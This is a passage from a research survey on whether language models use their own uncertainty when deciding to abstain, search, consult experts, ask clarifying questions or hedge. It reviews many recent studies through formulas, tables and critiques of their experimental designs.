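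Moon's small models had trouble even when they didn't have to work out a threshold or estimate their confidence. Moon showed them one of their earlier answers, told them how likely it was to be right, stated the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. With no question in the prompt, the average rose to 0.182. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this task. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

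A trained habit of answering is probably part of the explanation. Most tests give no credit for declining, so guessing never scores worse than declining, and developers who train models to do well on these tests encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) therefore proposes that tests state a confidence threshold in their instructions. A habit of answering would explain why the models Wu and colleagues tested declined a hopeless gamble but still answered a hopeless question. It would not explain why some of them declined questions when wrong answers carried no penalty.

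If this is a habit, it depends heavily on wording, since Moon reversed it with one line. The second RiskEval prompt also named the abstention reply but had almost no effect. This could be because, unlike Moon's line, it did not restrict the model to an answer or an abstention, or because the models were different. Promising a reward for declining may also weaken any such habit. According to Moon, *I-CALM* (2026) found that models' choices of when to answer were far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors, and RiskEval's models earned nothing by declining.

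A habit of answering, combined with difficulty applying the stakes, fits these results better than hidden confidence does. More capable models may have less of this difficulty. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Adam Kalai and colleagues declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had declined every question. Smolin and Wilder's best models did much better, but their tasks offered a choice between two actions, such as testing a patient or not, and a habit of answering questions would not favour either one. Researchers could give the same models both kinds of task at matching stakes to find out whether capability or the type of choice matters more.

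## Testing whether the model searches or asks for help when it is unsure

A model that declines to answer a question can't score a point on it. If an unsure model can search the web or ask an expert, it has a reason to do that instead. Ramsey's traveller faced the same choice when he considered crossing the fields to ask the way, except that the stranger always knew it. Search engines and experts are sometimes wrong, so a model also has to consider how reliable the help is.

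### When help is worth its cost

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, whoever supplies it. A model with confidence $c$ can expect a score of $c$ if it answers by itself. If it consults a source that is right with probability $a$, and consulting costs $k$ points, it can expect $a - k$. It should therefore consult the source when

$$c < a - k.$$

If the source is right 80% of the time and the penalty for asking is 0.1 points, the cut-off is 0.7. On average, asking gains 0.1 points for a model that is 60% sure and loses 0.25 points for one that is 95% sure. If the source is always right, the cut-off becomes $1 - k$, where $k$ is the penalty for asking. This is the traveller's formula with the right place worth 1 and the wrong place worth 0.

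A penalty for mistakes makes asking for help worthwhile more often. If every wrong answer loses $L$ points, including wrong answers from the source, the cut-off rises to $a - k/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 4, the cut-off is 0.78 instead of 0.7.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) penalizes help differently, by multiplying the reward for a right answer by a discount $\gamma$ if the model looked something up first. The model should then look things up when $c < \gamma a$, where $c$ is its chance of being right without help and $a$ is its chance of being right after looking something up. A discount of 0.875 and an accuracy of 80% after looking something up give the same cut-off of 0.7. Under this scheme, looking something up can never score worse than answering wrongly without help, because a wrong answer scores zero either way. A fixed penalty can push the score below zero, which makes a much stricter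 test possible.

A model can depart from the rule in several ways, which have different implications for its credence. It might consult equally often at every level of confidence, which would make it another Model B. It might consult whenever its confidence is below 95%, when the right cut-off is 70%. Its confidence would then guide its behaviour, and only the threshold would be wrong. Or it might search whenever a question contains a word such as "latest". People often use such words in questions that a model can't answer from memory, so this habit could be mistaken for a response to uncertainty.

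### Paying for help that cannot pay off

A study by You and colleagues gave seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) 2,291 questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to consult an expert. The largest model had 32 billion parameters. The expert was imaginary, with a stated accuracy of 60%, 80% or 95%. These three accuracies, three fixed fees and six penalties for waiting, from 0 to 1.5 points, made 54 sets of terms. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, so each model chose with the first token of its reply.

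Unlike Model B, all seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident. With no penalty for waiting, they asked on 38.3% to 97.9% of the tenth of questions they were least sure about, and on 0% to 52.0% of the tenth they were surest about. The logistic slopes, adjusted for the terms, imply that the odds of asking were about 4 to 32 times higher at 60% confidence than at 95%, depending on the model.

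They responded much less to the terms on offer. The table gives the range across the seven models, in percentage points.

| Change in terms | Change in asking if models followed the rule | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 | −15.6 to −10.1 | −0.6 to +14.4 |
| Accuracy of a free expert rises from 60% to 95% | +42.0 to +72.4 | −4.3 to +5.6 |

Four of the models asked at least 12 points *more* often once waiting had a small cost.

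The test is strictest when the penalty for waiting is highest, at 1.5 points. A correct answer from the expert then scores at most −0.5, which is less than the 0 the model would get for answering wrongly itself. The models still asked the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

Hidden confidence can't explain this result, because a guaranteed loss isn't worthwhile whatever a model believes about its own ability or the expert's. The models also don't seem to have wanted the right answer regardless of points, because then they should have asked a free expert far more often when its accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, and they did not.

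Difficulty with the arithmetic is a better explanation. In the question-free test described earlier, the models chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. When given the two expected scores, they did so 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. So the models could compare the scores but often failed to calculate them.

Calculating expected scores for the models didn't solve the problem when they had a real question to answer. The researchers added a table of these scores to science questions for three of the models. In the original version of the task, the accuracy of the models' own answers fell by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points, and none of the three models' scores improved significantly. Adding unrelated text of the same length did much less harm.

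Listing the expert as a fifth option might encourage models to ask, just as listing an option to decline might encourage declining in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. You and colleagues therefore also let eight models call a tool that returned the answer of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, whose stated accuracy was 64%. One model's confidence never varied. The other seven again asked more often when they were less confident, though the relationship was weaker. Raising the penalty for asking from 0.1 to 1.5 points changed the eight models' rates of asking by between −6.6 and +2.4 percentage points, whereas following the rule would have lowered them by 15.8 to 100 percentage points.

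The researchers also ran a simpler version on 46 models from nine developers, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest cost, 28 of the models clearly asked on more than 5% of questions, and 16 of those clearly asked on more than half. So the failure is common, but 18 models showed no clear sign of it. The results are a poor basis for ranking the models, because they replied in different formats and some were tested on only 100 questions at each cost. In further experiments, fine-tuning and an outside decision rule both improved scores, but the models did not make those decisions unaided.

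### A threshold in the wrong place

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured the point at which models switch from acting alone to asking a human. Eight models predicted the outcomes of recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or refer the case to a person. To control the models' confidence, the researchers told them how often a simple statistical pattern held. For example, they might tell a model that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700.

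All eight models referred fewer cases as the stated accuracy rose, although some of the curves were uneven. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the stated accuracy at which it would refer half of its cases. This varied widely, from 53% for GPT-5-mini to 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted referral rate was still above half at 100% accuracy.

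These differences aren't mistakes in themselves, since the prompt didn't say how bad an error is compared with a referral. If an error is four times as bad as a referral, and the human is always right, a model should refer cases when its confidence is below 75%. The researchers gave this ratio to two of the models, with and without extended reasoning. The table shows the share of decisions that followed the 75% rule.

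| Model | Costs not stated | Costs stated | More reasoning, costs not stated | More reasoning, costs stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Both models did best when they were given the costs and allowed to reason about them, although the reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition. Prompting can therefore partly correct a misplaced threshold, at least in these two models. You et al. might also have found a stronger response to costs if they had left reasoning on.

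Because the prompt states an accuracy, this tests whether models use confidence they are given. To estimate the models' own confidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy from the prompt and recorded how often each model referred cases. They then found the stated accuracy that had produced the same rate of referral. By this measure, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but for some groups of cases its confidence was as much as 38 percentage points too low or 27 too high.

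This method assumes that the model treats its own confidence just as it treats an accuracy stated in the prompt, so the method can't also test whether confidence guides referrals.

### Searching without regard to need

Pal and colleagues first asked their seven models 400 trivia questions, such as which sport besides football Jim Brown excelled in at university, and measured the models' confidence both as answer probability and as stated confidence. They then asked the same questions in a new conversation, where the models had a search tool that they could use without penalty and that would give reliably correct answers. The prompt told the models to use the tool only if they were unsure.

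Since the prompt didn't define "unsure", there was no correct confidence threshold for searching. The researchers instead checked whether each model searched less as its confidence rose. For each model, they sorted the questions into ten equal bands of confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of questions it answered without searching.

Most of the correlations were positive but moderate. The correlations for Mistral Small with stated confidence and Llama 3.1 8B with answer probability were close to zero. With only ten bands, chance alone would produce a correlation above 0.65 or below −0.65 about one time in twenty, so a moderate value for one model is weak evidence. A model with a value near zero may still have used its uncertainty, because a different measure of confidence might have predicted its searches.

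Models that answered more trivia questions correctly tended to search more consistently. The rank correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 when the researchers used answer probability and 0.53 when they used stated confidence.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared when models searched the web with how much searching helped. In one task, seven models described 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs. Each model did the task first without web search, then with compulsory search, and then with the choice of whether to search. The table shows factual accuracy scores for five of the models, with the share of questions on which they searched in brackets.

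| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

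Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither model's searches could have depended on its confidence. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as would have been best, but scored no better than it did without searching, so it probably searched on many of the wrong questions. However, the hindsight scores are too demanding a standard, because they take the better of two results for every question and so include luck that no model could have predicted.

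The researchers also asked the models whether they needed help, without mentioning any tool. GPT-OSS-120B's searches mostly matched its replies, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it needed no help. For most of the open models, a probe on internal activations was better than the model's own replies at predicting which questions it needed help with. But the models may not use that information when they decide whether to search.

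In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured what models could do without tools more thoroughly, by having each model answer every problem 1,024 times and recording the share of right answers. The problems were mathematical and the tool ran short Python programs, so the results may not carry over to web search.

The researchers found that models did not consistently make fewer tool calls on problems they could usually solve alone, as they should have if they called the tool when they needed it. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem on problems where over 90% of its unaided answers were right. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls on problems where fewer than 20% of their unaided answers were right.

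Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge what they know. If so, the models act on their confidence, but it is too low on easy problems and too high on hard ones. The same pattern would appear if their confidence were reasonable and they ignored it. We can't tell which explanation is right from the 1,024 answers, because the researchers used them to measure accuracy rather than confidence. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would have an accuracy of zero but might be certain it was right.

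The unnecessary calls did some harm. On school mathematics problems that Gemini 3 could usually solve alone, its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% when it had the tool. Part of this fall may be a selection effect, because the researchers chose problems on which the model had done well without the tool.

Training may explain why models make unnecessary calls. If developers reward a model only for its final answer, an unnecessary call doesn't reduce its reward. During such training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters went from making 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8. Further training with a small penalty for each call reduced the average number of calls on three tests from 5.1 to 1.7, while accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

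### Search triggered by wording

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five commercial models with their makers' search tools. Half of the 400 questions had widely known answers. The other half were about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the researchers believed was after the models' training data ended. One of these news questions was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi.

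GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the familiar ones. Problems with detecting searches and extracting answers make the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku unreliable.

Mistral Small, by contrast, searched on only 39 of its 191 valid news questions, although it got 38 of those 39 right. On 90 of the other 152, it replied that it had too little information to answer. If those replies reflect uncertainty, its uncertainty affected whether it answered but not whether it searched, which would be a narrow role for a credence.

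The news questions differed from the familiar ones partly in wording. Of the 200 news questions, 117 contained a time cue such as a year or the word "recent", but only one familiar question did. The table shows how often the models searched on news questions with and without such a cue.

| Model | With a time cue | Without a time cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
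| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

Time cues may explain almost all of Mistral's searches, but they can't explain most of those by GPT-5 mini and Grok, which searched on about 80% of the news questions that had no time cue. But a question about an exact price may look obscure even without a date. Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not measure confidence, so they couldn't check whether the models searched because they were unsure or because of how the questions looked. They could test this by adding "recent" to familiar questions, removing it from news questions, and checking whether the searches depend on the wording or on the model's confidence.

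You et al. changed the wording of their task while keeping the questions the same. In one version, asking an expert was free. Telling the models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds did not change the payoffs, but five of the seven models then asked more often, by 0.7 to 23.0 percentage points.

In the version with a real tool, they sometimes described the penalty for a call as a server delay that took off 0.01 points per second. Phi-4-mini-instruct's rate of asking fell from 68.6% to 29.7% as the delay grew to 20 seconds. At 150 seconds, the rate was back up to 70.8%, even though every call was then sure to score worse than a wrong answer. If the model's only problem had been too high a threshold, the rate would not have risen again as the delay grew.

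### Questions that no search can answer

Low confidence isn't always a reason to search. No website can settle who will be president of the United States in 2075, so the source's accuracy on this question is effectively zero. Under the rule $c < a - k$, the model shouldn't search, however unsure it is. If wrong answers have a penalty, it should decline to answer.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, using 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future. Others had a false premise, such as that tigers lay eggs, or left out an important detail, such as which Georgia the user meant when asking for its capital.

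The researchers tested nine models with and without a search tool. Search raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' average abstention fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, so the results are weak evidence that search generally makes models less likely to abstain.

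Searching once on an unanswerable question can be reasonable, since the model may need to check whether an answer exists, but continuing to search is harder to justify. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while it abstained less and less often on unanswerable ones.

The search results also mattered. On unanswerable questions, six models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when all the relevant documents seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when all of them suggested there was no answer. Some of this difference may come from the questions themselves, because searching for an obviously unanswerable question is more likely to turn up documents that say it has no answer. But a model's confidence before searching is a poor guide to what it should do afterwards, because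 the search gives it new evidence, which may be misleading.

GPT-4o-mini was less likely to abstain on the same question when it came after a series of answerable questions. An experimenter who measures confidence in a new conversation may therefore misjudge how unsure the model is after a long one.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence that a tool call is warranted from its confidence in its final answer, and notes that the two can be wrong in different directions. Experimenters need to measure both. Otherwise, if a model doesn't search for who will be president in 2075, they might conclude that it ignored its uncertainty, when it had correctly judged that searching would not help.

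## Testing whether the model asks clarifying questions when a request is unclear

A user who asks for the capital of Georgia may mean the country or the American state. A model can be certain that the two capitals are Tbilisi and Atlanta and still not know which one the user wants. Only the user knows what they meant, so a search engine or an expert can't help. If the user instead asks for the population of Tbilisi in 1926, the request is clear but the model may not know the answer, and asking the user what they meant wouldn't help.

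### Two uncertainties in one number

Suppose a model's confidence is the chance that its reply will be what the user wants. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the likeliest interpretation of the request, and $q$ its chance of answering correctly once it knows what the user means. If a reply to the wrong interpretation always fails, the confidence is

$$c = pq.$$

A model that can't tell which Georgia the user means has $p = 0.5$ and $q = 1$. A model that understands the question about Tbilisi but is only half sure of the figure has $p = 1$ and $q = 0.5$. Both have a confidence of 0.5, even though the first should ask the user and the second should look the answer up.

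Comparing several answers doesn't always separate the two uncertainties either. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) note in *CLAIM* that answers can vary widely even when a reasonable assumption would settle the request, and can agree even when the request leaves out something essential. They used disagreement among several models, along with a reasoning model's judgement, to label which requests needed a clarifying question, then trained one model on those labels. The model therefore learned when to ask from labels produced by this added procedure, rather than from its own uncertainty.

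### When a question is worth asking

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a program to output "the square of A + B", which could mean $(A+B)^2$ or $A^2+B$. Suppose the model scores 1 point for the right program and 0 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 points for asking a question because it takes up the user's time. Suppose also that the model can write either program perfectly and that the user's reply always shows which one they want.

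| Probabilities of the two interpretations | Expected score from guessing | Expected score from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The model should ask in the first case and write the likelier program in the second. If the model might also make mistakes in the program, guessing earns $pq$ on average and asking earns $q - k$, where $k$ is the cost of the question. Asking is worthwhile when

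$$q(1-p) > k.$$

So a model gains more by asking when it is less sure what the user wants and more sure it can write the program. If the user is equally likely to want either program, a model with only a 15% chance of writing either one correctly gains 0.075 points from the user's reply, which is less than the penalty for asking. If a wrong program loses 4 points, the gain from asking is five times as large, and a model that can write both programs perfectly should ask even when it is 95% sure which one the user wants.

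Another approach scores a question by how much its answer tells the model about the user's goal. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, define the score as

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left[\log P(g \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(g \mid x)\right],$$

where $g$ is a description of the user's true goal, $n$ is its length in tokens, $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ is the question and $A$ is the reply. Not asking scores zero.

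If we ignore the division by length, a question that settles the 50/50 case gains 1 bit of information. In the 95/5 case it gains 0.07 bits if the user wanted the likelier program and 4.32 bits if not, or 0.29 bits on average. The average gain is positive in both cases, so an ideal reasoner who cared only about information would ask both times. The reason not to ask at 95/5 is that a question takes the user's time, which this score leaves out. In practice, Deng and colleagues found that unnecessary questions could score below zero, because irrelevant text made the goal harder for the model to predict.

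They used the score to train a separate small model, which monitored an agent serving simulated retail and airline customers and decided when to ask them a question. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. The agents' own uncertainty did not prompt these questions. The training score came from the small model's own probabilities, but a higher success rate doesn't show that the small model asks more when those probabilities are more evenly spread.

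The formula above helps explain why the gain was small. One agent, Qwen3-8B, succeeded on 15.4% of tasks when the requests were vague and on only 18% when it had the user's full intent from the start. With such a low $q$, even perfect questions could not have helped much.

### Measuring the spread before the model can ask

To test whether a model's uncertainty prompts its questions, an experimenter has to vary how much a request leaves unspecified without changing how hard the task is. One way is to delete a detail from each of a set of complete requests, keeping the correct solution the same. As in the abstention tests, the experimenter measures confidence first, here by asking the model for the probability of each interpretation, and then lets it ask a question for a stated penalty. The model should ask more often when its probabilities were more evenly spread, but not when a complete request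 is merely difficult.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closest to this design. In its task, a person describes a puzzle piece and a model has to pick it out of 24. The researchers separately asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 for a probability for each piece, and used entropy to measure how spread out the probabilities were. They also rewrote the person's instructions at four levels, from overspecified to vague. Average entropy rose from 1.29 nats with the overspecified instructions to 2.77 with the vague ones, like going from about 4 equally likely pieces to 16.

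All three models were less likely to place a piece when their entropy was higher, though they didn't always ask a question instead. Their entropy was also higher on turns where they asked a question than on turns where they placed a piece. Since nothing outside the models determined when to ask, this is evidence that their own uncertainty affects whether they ask. But the correlation between entropy and asking was modest, at 0.18 to 0.39, and when the models saw the pieces as images, they asked on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns. A vague instruction might also trigger a question regardless of how uncertain the model is. A stronger test would compare equally vague instructions that leave the model more or less uncertain.

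In another version, the researchers kept the instructions the same and added pieces that looked like the right one. The error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but entropy hardly changed, and the models generally didn't hold back more often. They tended to put most of their probability on one look-alike instead of dividing it among several. The models failed to notice the ambiguity, but an experimenter who recorded only errors and questions couldn't have distinguished this from a failure to act on uncertainty.

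In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) had models pick one of three colour grids from a person's description. They first measured sampling confidence from five answers, then told the models to ask a clarifying question when uncertain. GPT-5-mini asked on 6% of the easiest rounds and 17% of the others. Without the option to ask, it had been right on 71% of the rounds it later asked about, compared with 91% overall.

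Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked questions in 24% of rounds, but no more often in harder ones, and its earlier confidence was only slightly lower in the rounds where it asked (87% against 91%). Only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. When a person answered them, its accuracy in those rounds fell from 78% to 74%. GPT-5-mini's high accuracy suggests that most of the descriptions were clear enough, so Qwen may have been unsure what it was seeing, and asking about the description would not fix that.

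Models can also recognize that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, though many also called clear questions ambiguous. But the models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time when they were simply given the ambiguous questions.

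This looks like Model B, which reports its uncertainty but doesn't act on it. However, a model can judge that a question has several meanings and still be 95% sure which one the user intends. Su and Cardie did not measure how likely the models considered each meaning, and they asked the models to answer directly, so some of the clarifying questions the models didn't ask may not have been worth asking.

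### Agents that report both uncertainties

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, June 2026) proposed that an agent report two numbers at each step. *Action confidence* is how likely its next action is to help complete the task, given its current understanding of the goal. *Request uncertainty* runs from 0, when the goal is fully specified, to 1, when critical details are missing. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the prompt tells the agent to ask for clarification.

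Matsnev tested this in a simulated online shop (WebShop) and a simulated household (ALFWorld), with 100 tasks for each model and method. He removed details from half the requests, such as the colour of a product or the place to put a mug. He compared the method with two prompts that asked for one confidence number and left the agent to decide when a goal was too ambiguous. One of the prompts also showed the agent its past confidence reports.

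He scored the agents by F1, which combines *precision*, the share of tasks the agent asked about that really were incomplete, with *recall*, the share of incomplete tasks it asked about:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The table shows averages over five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A decision is correct if the model asks about an incomplete request or doesn't ask about a complete one.

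| Method | Shop, F1 | Shop, correct decisions | Household, F1 | Household, correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One number, past reports in view | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Two numbers | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Reporting two numbers helped a good deal, but the shopping results were still poor. An agent that asked about every shopping request would have made slightly more correct decisions, as the last row shows. That row follows from half of the requests being incomplete. Deleting details may also have made the shopping tasks easier, since more products match a shorter description. If agents asked when they couldn't find a match, they would then have asked more about the complete requests.

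The improvement may not come from separating the two uncertainties. The new prompt also told agents to be meticulous and to consider whether a real user would have an unstated preference, which could have helped by itself. The prompt also gave agents the rule for when the number should lead to a question. The experiment therefore shows that models can to some extent judge whether a request is complete and follow a rule based on that judgement, but not that their uncertainty would lead them to ask without the rule.

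### Coding agents left to decide

ClarifyCodeBench controls for difficulty better. Fang and colleagues deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming tasks without changing the correct solution. At each turn, the model could ask one question or submit its program. On average, a task needed 1.65 questions, but GPT-5 asked 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29. Turning on extended reasoning reduced Claude's average to 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22 questions, more than needed, but many were not about the deleted details.

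In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) later ran newer models on the same tasks and added 80 complete tasks. They compared models that used CONTRA, a procedure for choosing questions, with models that decided for themselves when to ask. In the table, recall is the share of needed questions that the model asked, and precision is the share of its questions that were needed.

| Model | Recall, left to decide | Precision, left to decide | Recall, with CONTRA | Precision, with CONTRA |
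|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 14.3% | 20.6% | 34.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.1% | 59.3% | 36.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.8% | 44.7% | 44.3% | 58.7% |

When left to decide whether to ask, GPT-5.5 missed about 85% of the needed questions, and about 41% of the questions it did ask were scored as unnecessary. Two full coding agents running the model Qwen3.8-27B also missed most of the needed questions: Claude Code missed 94% and OpenHands missed 92%. On tasks with no details deleted, Claude Code asked at least one question 5% of the time, and OpenHands 32.5%. Some of the questions scored as unnecessary may have been sensible, because the scoring accepts only questions about the deleted details.

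CONTRA first has the model list questions with two plausible answers to each, and removes questions that are irrelevant or that the request already settles. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs per answer, and CONTRA runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, most of the programs for one answer produce the same output and most of the programs for the other agree on a different output. The model then chooses from the questions that are left or stops.

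This added procedure checks whether the user's reply would change the program, not how unsure the model is of the reply. A question with two possible replies can therefore pass as easily when the odds are 95/5 as when they are 50/50. That may be why the extra questions helped so little. CONTRA more than doubled GPT-5.5's recall, but the share of its programs that passed the tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. The model had probably guessed many of the missing details correctly. Neither study measured how sure the models were of those details, so a model's failure to ask a question isn't good evidence that it ignored its uncertainty.

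### When deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines about 500,000 real Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

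Complex tasks could prompt more questions for reasons other than uncertainty, and the data don't include the model's confidence. Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, which may or may not reflect doubt about what the user wanted. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so it may have learned to recognize them without using its own uncertainty. Anthropic could check by copying sessions from just before Claude stopped, and similar sessions where it continued, then asking each copy how likely it thought each interpretation of the request was.

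*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, reports less favourable results. The agents rarely asked clarifying questions, and users pushed back against their work in 45.7% of turns, often by correcting it or reporting failures. Some of this pushback would have happened even if the agents had asked more questions, since a clarifying question can't prevent an ordinary programming mistake.

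More recent models still ask many unnecessary questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operated computers for simulated users, who often left out requirements when they wanted information. On these information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated. The agents also asked more often on information tasks whose original version they had also failed (7.5% of cases, against 2.9% for the rest), so some of their questions may have come from difficulty with the task rather than doubt about the request.

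## Testing hedges and how firmly the model stands by an answer

An unsure model can also answer the question and say that it might be wrong. A user who reads "probably 1961" gets an answer and a reason to check it. If the model declines, the user gets no answer, even when the model would have been right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce that to 5% by declining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. They suggest that models should hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them.

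A hedge is informative only if the model uses it more often when it is less sure. If a model writes "I think" in every answer, readers can't use the phrase to tell which answers to check.

### Comparing wording with confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the usual measure of whether hedges match confidence. They divide a reply into separate claims. A claim's *decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone, which another language model estimates. Its confidence is a kind of sampling confidence: they ask the question 20 more times and take the share of new answers that don't contradict the claim. For a reply with $n$ claims, where claim $i$ has decisiveness $d_i$ and confidence $c_i$,

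$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|.$$

Suppose a model states plainly that Barack Obama is an American politician, then adds "I think he was born in 1961". A reader would give the claims probabilities of 100% and 60%. None of the 20 new answers contradicts the first claim, but 10 give a different year. The distances are 0 and 0.1, so faithfulness is 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95. Without "I think", the second distance would be 0.5 and faithfulness would fall to 0.75. Unnecessary hedging also lowers the score. If all 20 answers had agreed on 1961, the hedged reply would score 0.8 and the plain one 1. The score doesn't depend on whether the year is correct, so a model that gives the same wrong year every time scores highest by stating it plainly.

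Averaging this score over many questions can be misleading, because a model that never hedges will score 0.9 if its average confidence is 0.9. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten equal bands of confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and average the ten results. They call this *conditional mean faithful generation* (cMFG). A model that never hedges has a cMFG of about 0.5, however confident it usually is, as long as it has some answers in every band.

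Many models don't have answers in every band, and this can distort the score. A model with answers in every band can't score much below 0.25, even if it sounds certain whenever it is unsure and unsure whenever it is certain. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) applied two methods meant to bring models' confidence closer to their accuracy, and cMFG fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. They conclude that such methods harm hedging, but most of the scores after the methods were applied were below 0.2, so empty bands probably explain part of the fall.

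*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses cMFG*, a revised version of cMFG that averages only over the range of confidence a model shows. cMFG* puts the same number of answers in each confidence band and weights each band by its width.

Neither version has a fixed score for hedges that carry no information. The table shows what three models would score if their wording had nothing to do with their confidence.

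| Wording | Confidence ranges from 0 to 1 | Confidence ranges from 0.4 to 1 (cMFG*) |
|---|---|---|
| Always sounds certain | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Sounds certain to a random degree | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Always sounds 50% sure | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the score for random hedging too, but this is right only if the model switches between sounding completely certain and completely doubtful. A model that says "maybe" every time scores 0.75, so a score of 0.7 doesn't show that a model's hedges follow its confidence at all.

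### Hedging on request

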